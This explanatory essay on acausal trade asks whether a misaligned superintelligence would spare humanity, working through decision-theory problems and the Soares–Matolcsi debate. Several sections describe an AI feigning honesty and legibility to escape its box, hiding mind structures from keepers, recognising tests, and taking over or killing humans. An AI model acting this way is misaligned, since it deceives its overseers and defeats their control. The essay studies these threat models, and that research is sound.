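# Can humans be acausal trade partners for superintelligences?

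## What a deal without contact requires of each side

Acausal trade is a mutually beneficial exchange between agents who cannot interact, each acting on what it infers about the other. They may be too far apart for any signal to pass between them, or in different branches, the parallel histories that exist under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Neither can send an offer or punish cheating. Each still does the other a favour because it has reason to think that the other's behaviour is correlated with its own.

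The idea of a deal without contact comes from decision theory. Some people hope that a misaligned superintelligence would spare humanity as its side of such a deal. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every kind of thinking, and it is misaligned if its goals are not the ones its makers intended. The standard example is the paperclipper, which values only the number of paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who did much to develop the decision theory involved, think such an AI would not spare humanity. They disagree with the people who hope for a deal about what it would require of each side.

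### Cooperating with an exact copy

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) begins with a prisoner's dilemma played against a perfect psychological twin. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know they reason the same way, and neither can affect what the other does.

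Causal decision theory (CDT) says to choose the act with the best causal effects. A CDT agent defects, because defecting adds $1,000 whatever her twin does. Evidential decision theory (EDT) says to choose the act that would be the best news about the world. An EDT agent cooperates, because her cooperating would be strong evidence that her twin will too. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of views, including the functional decision theory of the paper's title, that say to choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. An LDT agent also cooperates, because her twin is running the same procedure. Two CDT agents therefore get $1,000 each, while two EDT agents or two LDT agents get $1 million each.

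EDT and LDT agree here for different reasons, and in the smoking lesion problem those reasons lead to different choices. In that imaginary world smoking is harmless, but a lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them lung cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer $1,000,000. On the standard formulation, an EDT agent abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An LDT agent smokes because her reasoning doesn't affect whether she has it. Her twin's choice, by contrast, comes from the same reasoning as hers, a link that Yudkowsky and Soares call "subjunctive dependence". A follower of LDT needs that link in order to trade, while a follower of EDT needs only correlation.

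Two agents can trade without contact even if they aren't copies of each other and want different things. Suppose one agent cares mostly about having time and another mostly about having space, and either may find itself in a universe rich in what the other wants. Both do better on average if each serves whichever goal the local resources suit. An agent can follow this policy without knowing that its partner exists, by estimating how likely the partner is to exist and doing more for it the higher that probability is. But it has to guess what the partner wants, and the weaker party must be able to do something that the stronger one values enough to give something in return.

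### How good a predictor has to be

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, replaces the twin with a predictor who has been right 99% of the time. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. Before she left, the predictor put the million in the opaque box only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. CDT agents take both boxes because nothing they do can change the contents, while EDT and LDT agents take only the opaque one. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is the same problem as the twin dilemma. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the agent as having a kind of twin inside the predictor's mind.

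The predictor can be much worse than 99% accurate. Let p be the chance that she is right, whichever choice the agent makes. Taking one box is then worth p × $1,000,000 on average. Taking both is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, since the million is there only if she made a mistake. One box is the better choice when

p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

2p × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000

p > 0.5005

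So an agent who values each extra dollar equally should take one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. At exactly 50.05% both choices are worth $500,500. (A CDT agent rejects the whole calculation, because it lets the chance of a full box vary with a choice that cannot cause the box to be full.)

The agent's decision depends on sensitivity, the degree to which one party's choice would differ if the other party's choice differed, and accuracy is a slightly misleading measure of it. Let a be the chance that the box is full if the agent takes one box, and b the chance that it is full if she takes both. Taking one box has the higher expected payoff when (a − b) × 1,000,000 is more than 1,000, which means that a exceeds b by more than 0.001. That gap measures sensitivity. The agent needs some sensitivity, but very little, because the prize that depends on her choice is a thousand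 times the one that doesn't.

Soares describes a case in which the other party's action doesn't depend on the agent's choice. An entity called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, tells an LDT agent that the contents are already settled, and lets it take either or both. The agent takes both. Omicron would have filled the first box anyway, so leaving the $1,000 behind gains the agent nothing. Even a perfect record of filling the box for people who take only one would not give the agent a reason to do the same.

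Soares's other case is a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. An LDT agent defects and, with the payoffs above, collects $1,001,000, because the rock cooperates whatever the agent does. Soares uses the case to show that LDT agents cooperate when doing so gets them more of what they want, not out of niceness to one another, as their reputation suggests.

He adds a qualification: an LDT agent does cooperate with rocks if, for example, 10% of the players it might meet are rocks and the other 90% cooperate only with agents who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the twin dilemma's payoffs, an agent known to exploit rocks would average $101,000 per game, while one that cooperates with them would average $1,000,000. Exploiting rocks would earn more only if they made up more than 99.9% of the players. The threshold is that high because exploiting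 a rock brings in only $1,000 extra. If the rock were sitting on a large part of everything the agent could ever own, exploiting rocks would be the better policy even if they were a much smaller share of the players.

### Who pays first

In these cases nobody has to hand anything over before the other side has acted. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, one side has to go first. A man is stranded in the desert with no money on him, and a driver will take him to town only if she expects him to pay once he gets there. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens the case to Newcomb's problem, with the driver as the predictor, and values the risk of being left behind at a loss of $1,000,000.

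The hitchhiker is already safe once he reaches town. Paying the driver then has no good effects for him, so a CDT agent keeps his money. It also brings him no good news, so an EDT agent does the same. A driver who can predict this leaves either kind of agent in the desert. An LDT agent would pay, so the driver gives him the lift.

Say the fare is $1,000. Let a now be the chance that the driver picks up a man who would pay, and b the chance that she picks up a man who would not. Being someone who pays is worth it when (a − b) × 1,000,000 is more than a × 1,000. If she reliably picks up payers, a − b has to be more than about one in a thousand, as it was with the boxes. If she picks up everyone, she cooperates unconditionally, like a rock with "cooperate" written on it, so a − b is zero and an LDT hitchhiker leaves without paying.

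The driver has to predict whether the hitchhiker will pay, because she spends time and petrol on the ride before he does. The hitchhiker does not need to predict whether she will drive him, since he can see that he is in town by the time he owes anything. He does need to know whether she could tell payers from non-payers, because that determines whether he has any reason to pay.

Humans and a misaligned AI could each take either role. Suppose first that humans hold an AI on a sealed computer and release it in return for half of the universe later. The humans are the driver. Their decision has to depend on whether this particular AI will hand over the half in the far future, when it is much more capable and nobody can force it to. If they would also have released a traitor that seemed equally trustworthy, the AI gains nothing by keeping the deal. Soares thinks humans would be in this position.

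Now suppose that the AI acts first, by sparing humanity, and that humans are to make paperclips in return. The AI has to predict whether they will, and it is well placed to do so. The modelling asymmetry, the gap between how well a superintelligence can predict humans and how well humans can predict it, helps the deal here, though it was the main obstacle when humans acted first. But an AI that has taken over the world already controls whatever the survivors could give it, and it can make its own paperclips. Somebody else would have to make paperclips for it, somewhere it does not control.

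A payer in another branch, however, never sees whether the AI spared anyone, just as the AI never sees the paperclips. With no contact, both parties are in the driver's position, and each must work out what the other does without observing it.

### Predicting a partner and resembling one

The first of two ways to get the required dependence is prediction. If each of two players has a computer that perfectly simulates the other's brain, each can check whether the other would accept a deal and stick to it, and cooperate only in that case. This risks a regress, because each simulation contains a player consulting a simulation. The blogger Scott Alexander avoids it by having each player negotiate the terms with the model of the other, confident that the other player is running the same negotiation and will reach the same result. Backing out at the last moment doesn't help, because a good enough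 simulation would have predicted it.

The other way is correlation, where neither side models the other in any detail. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Even if the calculators differ in design, someone who sees one show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure what the other shows. Douglas Hofstadter had earlier used the term "superrationality" for cooperation between people who each realise that the others are reasoning as they are. In one of his games, twenty players who cannot communicate may each ask for a billion dollars, but a player gets it only if nobody else asks. A player who assumes that all twenty will reason alike should ask with a probability of one in twenty. The chance that exactly one player asks is then about 38%, whereas if all of them asked, none would get anything.

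Under LDT, prediction and correlation are closely related, since a good prediction of an agent is in effect another run of her decision procedure. But prediction requires humans to foresee what a superintelligence will do, while correlation requires only that some of their reasoning run parallel to the superintelligence's. Correlation is the basis of evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which agents cooperate with distant agents because their own choices are evidence about what the others will choose.

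### The hope of being spared

The hope is only that a misaligned AI that has taken over would leave humanity a planet or a star because doing so benefits the AI. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted to the SL4 mailing list in 2007. In Matolcsi's own version, a civilisation that succeeded in aligning its AI compensates the misaligned one.

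Nelson imagined a rogue AI that wants only to calculate some number to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware. He proposed that people promise in advance that, if they ever get a friendly AI, they will have it create a copy of the rogue with the same beliefs and observations and watch what it does. They would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it attacked humanity, and let it finish if it relented. The real rogue has read about the promise and cannot tell whether it is the copy. In a more formal sketch, Nelson gave the AI a reward of 1 for taking over ruthlessly and 0.999 for taking over while leaving people reasonable freedom, so a chance of more than one in a thousand that it was the simulated copy would be enough to restrain it. He thought the plan was unlikely to work but worth trying, given the stakes. Nelson called this deterrence,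 but others on the list reworked it into cooperation between the rogue and the friendly AI, which is much closer to a trade.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a similar idea, which he called "anthropic capture", in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 13*, part of a reading-group guide to the book, lists it as a way of limiting what an AI does. The AI suspects that it is in a simulation and behaves in the way it expects the simulators to reward. Bostrom thought the effect would depend heavily on what the AI wants. An AI that would be content with forty-five virtual paperclips could get them inside a simulation, so it has a strong reason to please whoever might be running one. An AI that considers twice as many paperclips twice as good can achieve far more if its world is real, so it may act as though it were certain that it is.

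Later that year, in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) proposed deliberately making an AI open to acausal trade, as insurance. Its designers would give it a small extra goal, for instance that AIs elsewhere each build a "cookie", a trivial object such as a particular one-megabyte file. If the main goal went wrong and the AI wanted to make paperclips, it would still do favours for distant AIs in return for cookies, and some of those AIs might ask it to look after humanity. In his example the AI commands 10^11 galaxies, and its score rises by up to a tenth as the share of alien AIs that build the cookie goes from none to all. Getting another 1% of them to build it is then worth 0.1% of its galaxies, or 10^8. (Bostrom gives 10^9, ten times what his formula yields.) Suppose the aliens capture 1% of that, that 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and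 that those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. Humanity still ends up with about a hundred galaxies. Bostrom was less hopeful about an AI without the extra goal. A plain paperclip maximiser might see no benefit in such trades, for example because it values only paperclips that it has itself caused to exist.

Alexander's essay, written half in jest for April Fools' Day 2018, describes a "values handshake", a merger between superintelligences that would otherwise fight. If one wants paperclips and the other thumbtacks, and both agree that the first would win a war with 60% probability, they can replace themselves with a single successor that pursues the two goals in a 60–40 mix. Alexander then imagines superintelligences in separate universes doing the same by modelling one another, until all of them have joined one pact. He also gives an example of a simpler trade, in which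 a superintelligence that wants paperclips spares a small undeveloped civilisation in its own universe, and in return a benevolent superintelligence in another universe turns an uninhabited star into paperclips. The civilisation takes no part in that deal. Alexander does include mortals in the pact, but only as provisional members, who can further the pact's goals in their own world and hope for a reward but cannot carry out a full values handshake.

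## The objection: people cannot tell which AI would keep its word

In item 34 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) claims that humans cannot take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences. One reason he gives is that humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity, and expects the twenty to cooperate with one another but not with humans.

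Yudkowsky's next item gives an example of such a deal. An AI that secretly wants staples designs nanotechnology, and people have another AI, which secretly wants paperclips, check the designs. The designer can commit to sharing half of the universe with any checker that approves the designs, even if it doesn't know what the checker wants. But the checker must be able to verify this commitment, so that it approves the designs only if the commitment is real. He adds that this requirement rules out human-level minds.

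Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, makes the argument at length. (Yudkowsky wrote a few of the paragraphs.)

### Half the universe for letting it out

Soares's main example is a paperclipper on a sealed computer, whose keepers would release it in return for half of the universe that it can reach from Earth. He doesn't think it would come to a deal. He expects that the AI would hack or manipulate its keepers, or that some committee would let it out because a competitor was close behind. But he argues that the deal would fail even if nobody could hack the keepers and the choice really was theirs.

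The keepers look through the AI's code, don't fully understand it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep its promise to give them half the universe. That would give them a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than anything they can expect from the next misaligned AI, so they let it out. Much later, when it is far more intelligent and has gathered its resources, the AI considers whether the keepers would have acted differently if it had been going to cheat. They would have released any traitor that looked the same to them, so it keeps everything and gets twice as many paperclips. The keepers' 50% estimate was also a bad guess, because an AI that knows they decide this way has no reason to keep its promise.

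Soares doesn't put a number on how much the keepers' decision has to depend on the AI's honesty, but the set-up is simple enough to work one out. Count everything the AI could reach as 1, and let s be the share it is supposed to pay. As with the hitchhiker, let a be the chance that the keepers release it if it would pay, and b the chance that they release it if it would not. An AI that pays keeps 1 − s when they release it, and an AI that stays in the box gets nothing. Paying is therefore the better policy when

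a × (1 − s) > b

a / b > 1 / (1 − s)

If the keepers want a share s of the universe, they have to release honest AIs more than 1/(1 − s) times as often as traitors. That means more than twice as often for half of the universe, more than ten times as often for 90%, and just over 1.01 times as often for 1%.

In a simpler case, the keepers never turn away an honest AI and catch a traitor with probability q. Then a is 1 and b is 1 − q, and the AI keeps its word only if q is greater than s. Keepers who catch 30% of traitors could get a little under 30% of the universe, but they would get nothing if they asked for half.

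### Looking honest

As long as an AI's mind is a huge collection of numbers with parts that nobody understands, a treacherous AI can offer any argument for its honesty that an honest one can. One reply is that if both sides gain from the deal, a superintelligence should be clever enough to secure it by being legible, meaning that an observer can reliably read its future decisions from its workings. Soares agrees that the AI has a strong incentive to be legible, but it has an even stronger one to look legible while planning to cheat, because then it can escape and keep everything. Letting it argue for its own honesty also gives it more chances to fool its keepers.

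Testing the AI doesn't solve this problem. Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin* that an AI which understands its situation can choose how to behave in front of people, so good behaviour is weak evidence of what it intends. Training it against a detector of bad thoughts is also risky, because this partly improves its thoughts and partly makes the bad ones harder to detect.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its current models have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, but says the models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this assessment for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked solely from Anthropic's report and call their review "relatively lightweight".

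An AI could also use the parts of its mind that humans don't understand to cheat them without losing its other partners. Soares imagines a paperclipper that adds a few pieces to its own mind that its human keepers can't understand. They see a complicated system that mostly looks like an honest trader. An alien superintelligence reads the same mind and sees that it cooperates only with those who can tell that its password is "potato". The alien can tell, so the paperclipper deals honestly with it while cheating the humans.

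Some other traders might refuse on principle to deal with an AI that cheats the weak. Others might barely be able to read its mind, and the extra pieces would stop them. Soares doubts that the AI would lose as much as half the universe by losing these partners, though he doesn't know how much obscurity would serve it best. A commenter on his post is less sure, because for some goals the goods that aliens could offer might be worth many universes. An AI with such goals would have to be careful not to scare traders away.

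### How well one side has to read the other

Yudkowsky has said that his argument for cooperating with less smart players was not about players as dumb as humans. In the comments on the same post, Wei Dai, another contributor to this branch of decision theory, recalled an exchange from about fifteen years before in which Yudkowsky made the argument. Smart players should cooperate even when they could get away with defecting, Yudkowsky had said, because less smart players would predict the defection. Dai took this to cover humans, and it seemed to follow that people could "cooperate" by building an unaligned superintelligence, which would return the favour. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant players who could still simulate the others faithfully.

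Even experts can fail to predict whether a program will cooperate when they know how it works. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's source code. Each program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other will cooperate with it, and defects if it doesn't find one, so no opponent can exploit it. Two of these programs will cooperate with each other if the limit is high enough, though it seems as if each would depend on the other's decision until both reached the limit and defected. None of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whom Critch asked got the right answer at first.

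The explanation comes from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If there were a short enough proof that both programs cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. So the statement "if there is a short enough proof that they cooperate, then they cooperate" is provable. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove a statement of this form can also prove its second half outright, here that both programs cooperate. Critch showed that a version of the theorem still holds when proofs have a maximum length, as they do on any real computer.

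The programs don't have to be copies or have equal computing power. Any two programs that follow the rule will cooperate if both of their limits are above a certain threshold, even if one limit is far higher than the other. But each program needs the other's complete source code, which Critch calls "an extreme scenario for two humans, but trivial for computer systems". Each must also search through longer proofs when the other's code is longer, and the length of the proofs has to grow faster than the length of the code. So even a much weaker program has to prove things about the whole of its partner's code, which humans cannot do with a superintelligence. Critch also assumes that each side cooperates whenever it can prove that the other will. But a paperclipper that could prove its keepers would release it whatever it did would be better off cheating.

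*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which only one side can read the other. Alice can hand her savings of $100,000 to a company's AI. If the AI is honest, she and the company each make $25,000. If it isn't, the company takes $150,000, which is her savings plus all of the profit. For $7,000, Alice can first simulate the AI to find out what it will do. Without this option, she would keep her money in the bank. With it, there is a stable outcome in which she simulates the AI five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without simulating, while the company makes it dishonest 7% of the time. On average, Alice then gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

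Alice's rate of checking, five times out of six, follows from the release ratio. She always trusts an honest AI, but a dishonest one gets her money only when she doesn't check, which is one time in six. Successful cheating earns the company six times as much as honesty, so its expected earnings are the same either way. If she checked any less often, the company would always cheat.

This works only if the simulation is perfectly accurate, the AI will really run on the simulated code, and the AI can't tell a simulation from reality. Kovařík and colleagues expect the last condition to become harder to meet as AIs improve.

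They also assume that Alice can foresee the outcome of any random choice the AI makes. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption, so a simulation shows her only the odds. In this version, she can gain $20,000 or lose $100,000 by trusting the AI. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will still trust an AI that cheats slightly less than one time in six, so its owner sets it to cheat about that often. Her expected gain is then too small to cover the cost of simulating, so she stops simulating, and with no way to check the AI, she doesn't trust it at all.

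They prove that this kind of simulation doesn't help in any game where the AI sees what the other player has done before it acts. The boxed AI is in that position, since it decides whether to keep its word after the keepers have let it out. Simulation can help again if Alice can trust the AI only partially without the AI being able to tell, but it's hard to see how anyone would do that with a superintelligence.

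### Agreeing on a price

Keepers who could read the AI's mind would still have to specify what they want. In Soares's example, they ask for half the universe in diamonds and explain that a diamond is carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral pattern. But that explanation is in English, and the AI doesn't plan in English. Asking for good things in general is harder. If people taught the AI what "good" means by labelling examples, they will have mislabelled some bad things that looked good. The AI may then have learned to aim for whatever people would label as good.

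A commenter objected that a superintelligence would know what people meant, probably better than they do. That is probably true, but the keepers still need to confirm that its promise refers to what they meant, and that no hidden part of its mind will overwrite the promise later. A smaller request, such as to leave the Earth and the Sun alone, would at least be easier to describe than a good future.

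Competition between labs makes the keepers' position worse. Suppose they insist on half the universe, and another lab will soon release an AI that wants staples. Another commenter suggests that the paperclipper could stay illegible, so that the keepers never release it and the staple AI takes over. In return, the staple AI would fill three quarters of the universe with paperclips and the rest with staples. Both AIs would do better than if the keepers had got their half, and humanity would get nothing. The commenter thinks people might still get a galaxy or ten, because being released six months earlier is worth something to the paperclipper.

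Soares also argues that anyone who could make the bargain wouldn't need it. Keepers who can verify that an AI will do good things as its side of a deal should also be able to verify the simpler fact that an AI will do good things without one. They could refuse to run the paperclipper until it had written the code for a second AI which, as far as they could verify, would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humanity values. If it refused, they could store it on a disk and try a different one. (The commenter with the staple example doubts that this would work, since all the AIs they might build could have the same policy of turning down poor offers.)

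But checking one promise may be easier than building an aligned AI. In *Logical Decision Theories*, a reply to Soares, Noosphere89 (2022) expects that people will be able to get an AI to reveal enough of what it knows to stop it from fooling them into a deal, though perhaps not with a method that works on every AI. Noosphere89 doesn't explain how. Another commenter on Soares's post suspects that predicting whether an AI would repay its creators could be harder than aligning it. The promise is narrower than alignment, since the people holding the AI only have to check what it will do with one share of its resources, and an AI that wants to get out has a reason to help them. But the promise also has to survive any changes the AI makes to its own mind in the meantime, and the same problem is a large part of what makes alignment difficult.

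### Asking for one star

People who only hope to be spared need only one star system rather than half of the universe. Soares estimates that one star system is about 10^-24 of what an AI from Earth could reach. With a share s that small, keepers who never turn away an honest AI need only a chance above 10^-24 of catching a traitor, and it seems absurd that they couldn't manage that.

The AI's choice depends on its own estimate, when it has to keep its word, of the chance that its keepers would have caught it. The probability of guessing 80 coin tosses in a row is about 10^-24, so the AI needs roughly 80 coin tosses' worth of evidence that they would not have caught it (Soares says about 75). He thinks a superintelligence willing to spend a star's worth of resources on studying humans could collect that much evidence, especially if it had scans of their brains or had watched them overlook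 the password.

People are surely more likely to release an aligned AI than a misaligned one, and by far more than one part in 10^24. Soares replies that this compares AIs with different code. The paperclipper cares whether the people who examined its own code would have decided differently if it were going to behave differently. He grants that they have a better than 10^-24 chance of reading the code correctly. But a correct reading would leave traces, and the AI can look for them and keep its word only if it finds them.

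Soares calls the 10^-24 a guess, and it is a shaky one. Eighty coin tosses are that convincing only if they are independent. A recording of the keepers staring at the wrong part of the code contains far more than 80 bits, but all of them are misleading if the recording is fake or if the AI has misunderstood how people make decisions. The AI can't be more confident in its conclusion than it is that it has avoided such mistakes. A superintelligence might be that confident, but Soares doesn't show that it would be.

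The result also depends on the AI's goals, because s is a share of what the AI values rather than a share of matter. If each extra star is worth less to it than the last, sparing one gives up less than 10^-24 of what it values, and 80 tosses are no longer enough. Soares accepts that small gifts are easier to get than large ones. He allows that his numbers may be wrong and that humanity might get a few kilograms of matter to run minds on, though he expects it to get nothing.

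One commenter agrees with him about large shares of the universe but thinks he fails to rule out gifts of between a millionth and a trillionth of it. Those gifts are far bigger than a star system, so the AI would need less evidence to refuse them, only about 20 to 40 coin tosses' worth. If it gave that much anyway, it would probably be for a reason other than its keepers' ability to catch it cheating, such as getting something in return from somebody else.

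## The first reply: a surviving civilisation makes the deal, not present-day humans

A human civilisation in another branch that aligned its superintelligence could make the deal instead of present-day humans. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi proposes that such a civilisation should reward misaligned AIs that spare their humans, for example by giving them ten planets in exchange for the one they leave to humans.

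In this version of the deal, the AI has to predict that the survivors will keep their side, and the survivors have to predict whether the AI would spare anyone, which they can do with a superintelligence of their own. People alive today don't have to read an AI's code. They only supply evidence of what the survivors will want, and Matolcsi wrote mainly to leave some where a future AI could find it. Bostrom's "Hail Mary" proposal also delegates the modelling, in that case to the AI itself and the distant AIs that might build it cookies.

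### Testing the AI in a simulation

In Matolcsi's version, the survivors simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI, in enough detail to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over. (If computer simulations weren't good enough, they could use real planets under a fake sky.) When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the survivors watch what it does. To pass, it must stop anyone building a rival AI, otherwise leave people alone, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it is clever enough to work out whether its world is a simulation. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, while one that fails gets at most a server to run on.

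Now suppose an AI takes over the real Earth. It can't tell whether this is a test, and if the survivors run enough tests, it probably is. If it passes, it gives up one planet if the world is real and gains ten if the world is simulated. It can still conquer the rest of the universe afterwards. As it does, it will grow more confident that its world is real, since simulating so much space would take a lot of effort, but by then it will already have changed its own code.

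The survivors don't have to explain to the AI what a good future is, either. The AI has to guess what they would reward, which Matolcsi compares to guessing which answers people would upvote during training. He would give the AI ten planets for leaving humanity alone, minus a deduction for anyone killed in the takeover, and two planets for leaving at least some people alive and free.

Matolcsi considers this basically the same as acausal trade. The survivors give up planets so that humans elsewhere can keep one, and a simulation is one way to find out what the AI would do. Soares and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the post, think a sensible AI wouldn't care how many simulations there were. If it wants as many paperclips as possible across all branches, a million simulations that each give it ten planets are worth the same to it as one that gives it ten million.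 Matolcsi agrees, but he would still run the million in case the AI doesn't reason like that. A CDT agent, for instance, might spare people if it thought it could be inside the survivors' simulation, because sparing them might then cause the survivors to give it planets.

### The price of a planet

The price depends on how much of reality the survivors control. On the many-worlds view, branches have different weights, which work like probabilities. Let q be the survivors' share of the total weight, and suppose a paperclipper controls the rest. If its policy is to spare one planet, it loses that planet in its own branches and gains n planets in the survivors' branches. It comes out ahead when

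q × n > 1 − q

n > (1 − q) / q

At q = 10%, the survivors have to give more than nine planets for each one spared, so Matolcsi's ten is just enough. At q = one in ten billion, they have to give about ten billion, which is still a tiny part of the 10^24 or so star systems that Soares thinks an AI from Earth could reach. Matolcsi says ten is a made-up number, and the survivors would set the real one after working out how lucky they had been.

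The formula assumes that the AI values every planet equally and that the survivors reward only AIs that would spare people. An AI that mostly wants to stay alive, or to finish some limited task, has little use for an extra planet, so a smaller offer would persuade it to spare people.

Soares objected that the survivors cannot know which AI to compensate. AIs with different goals might have taken over, and paperclips are worthless to one that wants gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that the survivors can pick one at random. Suppose there are k equally likely kinds of AI. Each kind takes over in one k-th of the failed branches, and if the survivors choose by a quantum lottery, they compensate it in one k-th of the branches where they survive. Each kind therefore gives up and receives one k-th as much as it would if it were the only kind, so the exchange rate stays the same.

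Soares then doubted that the survivors could list the right AIs to simulate. If a gas was once squeezed into the corner of a box, it's easy to make up a plausible arrangement of its particles now, but hardly any made-up arrangement would return to the corner if time ran backwards. The survivors might likewise use nearly all their resources simulating plausible AIs that hardly exist in any branch. Matolcsi replied that the AI can't tell a world with a real history from a well-made invention either. If half of all civilisations survive and each survivor simulates two takeovers, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one. An AI that has just taken over should therefore assign a two-thirds probability to being in a simulation, whatever its world looks like.

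Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on this, with judges to settle it, and Soares withdrew the objection while they were drafting the terms. The survivors could also wait for real aliens in their own universe to launch a misaligned AI, and test that AI. Soares still thinks it would be hard to fool a superintelligence about whether its world is real, and simulated offers would be worth much less if the survivors couldn't do so.

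### Rival simulators and threats

Soares had also written that an AI has no particular reason to expect simulators to reward it for being nice to humans, since they might reward anything. Matolcsi thinks the AI would consider who would simulate Earth at this moment in its history, and humanity's descendants are an obvious candidate. A commenter pointed out that an AI that had won could also run simulations, to convince its younger self that it could safely ignore the survivors. But running simulations takes few resources compared with outbidding the survivors' rewards. A paperclipper has no reason to give up ten planets to get one, whereas some humans would gladly do so to save the Earth.

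Nelson's 2007 plan was to switch off any simulated AI that attacked humanity. Soares objects that a promise to punish is a threat, and that agents following logical decision theory (LDT) ignore threats so that others have no reason to make them. Matolcsi agrees, and wants even the AIs that fail his test to end up glad to have been created.

Soares thinks the plan would still threaten an AI that cares about its own experiences and counts every copy of itself. If most of its copies can earn only a few planets, the AI would rather the survivors had never made them, and the survivors would have had no reason to make them if they knew the AI would refuse the deal. Greenblatt suspects that a large enough payment would make even this AI happy to be simulated. The offer doesn't threaten a paperclipper, because simulating a copy of it doesn't reduce the number of paperclips.

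### How rare success is

The objection that could do the most damage is that q might be absurdly small. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of aligning AI need not think that it succeeds in 20% of branches. They may be unsure whether the problem is within humanity's reach at all, and if it isn't, humanity fails in almost every branch. Suppose success would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds. The survivors' share is then 2^-75, and sparing one star costs them about 4 × 10^22 stars. Soares takes this to be the point at which they couldn't buy a single star with everything they own. (With 10^24 star systems to spend, they would reach it at about 80 events.)

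Matolcsi doesn't believe the outcome is so nearly fixed. For example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan could halt chip production and give people more time. Greenblatt offered a counter-estimate based on Soares's own career. It assumes that Soares is 35 and that the chance of an AI takeover would be one in ten billion higher if Soares had never been born. If his effect were much smaller, he might do better to work on something else. Whether he was born depended on about one bit of quantum randomness 35 years ago. So a few chance events since then can change the risk by at least one in ten billion, which is nearly four trillion times 2^-75. Even within the last ten years, luck could have spared him an illness and given him another week of work, which would have lowered the risk by about one in ten trillion.

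Greenblatt admits that the argument is messy, and it has a gap because it averages over everything Soares thinks possible. Soares's work could matter a great deal if the outcome is close and make no difference if Earth is doomed, which is the case where people need rescuing. Soares says much the same, that his reason to act comes from the worlds where his choices matter. But he grants that 75 bits would very likely be enough if they could be used fifty years ago, because that would change who was born. His best guess is that starting from today would take more than 75 bits, though he hadn't thought about it in detail.

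Matolcsi argues that the surviving civilisation could have split off from ours fifty or even two hundred years ago, since it could have had the same worries about AI and could make the deal just as well. Soares replies that the earlier the split, the more lost populations the survivors have to save, and the less reason they have to care about ours. An earlier split doesn't change how much the survivors would have to offer, because q already compares all the survivors with all the failures, but it does make it less obvious that they would want to make the deal.

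### Aliens as insurers and as buyers

Greenblatt would include aliens in the deal as well. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to their AI, and the inhabitants of each would give as much as a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. If they agree to rescue one another, they die only if all three planets lose control, so the risk for each falls from 50% to 12.5%.

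Soares doubts that humanity could get such a good deal. He argues that a competent civilisation can find out that it is competent, and would then no more pool its risk with humanity than people would share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who has a large tumour. Greenblatt replied that the pool could consist entirely of civilisations that look about as capable as humanity. Even if alignment turns out to be very hard, he expects more than 0.1% of them to succeed. Each successful civilisation would then have to give up at most 999 planets for every failed one to receive a planet, a tiny share of what it would own if it controlled whole galaxies. But Soares sees a decent chance that civilisations like ours nearly all succeed or nearly all fail together, and insurance doesn't help much against that.

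The survivors also have to compete with other bidders. For example, an AI in another doomed branch might offer to turn its last two planets into paperclips if the paperclipper turns its own last planet into staples. Matolcsi expects few other bidders to want the Earth in particular, so the survivors should be hard to outbid for it.

Soares thinks people are more likely to end up with aliens whom the AI meets in its own universe. Those aliens could offer a star for a copy of the people who built the AI, without needing to hide or run tests. An AI that expected this would have a reason to store people's minds before killing them. The buyers might revive them kindly or want them for some alien purpose. Greenblatt points out that stored minds can be copied, so selling them to one buyer doesn't have to prevent a sale to another. Soares has conceded that the share of aliens who would buy humans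 out of obligation, rather than on a whim, is not vanishingly small. He still thinks it fair to describe this future as one in which the AI kills everyone.

### Whether the survivors would pay

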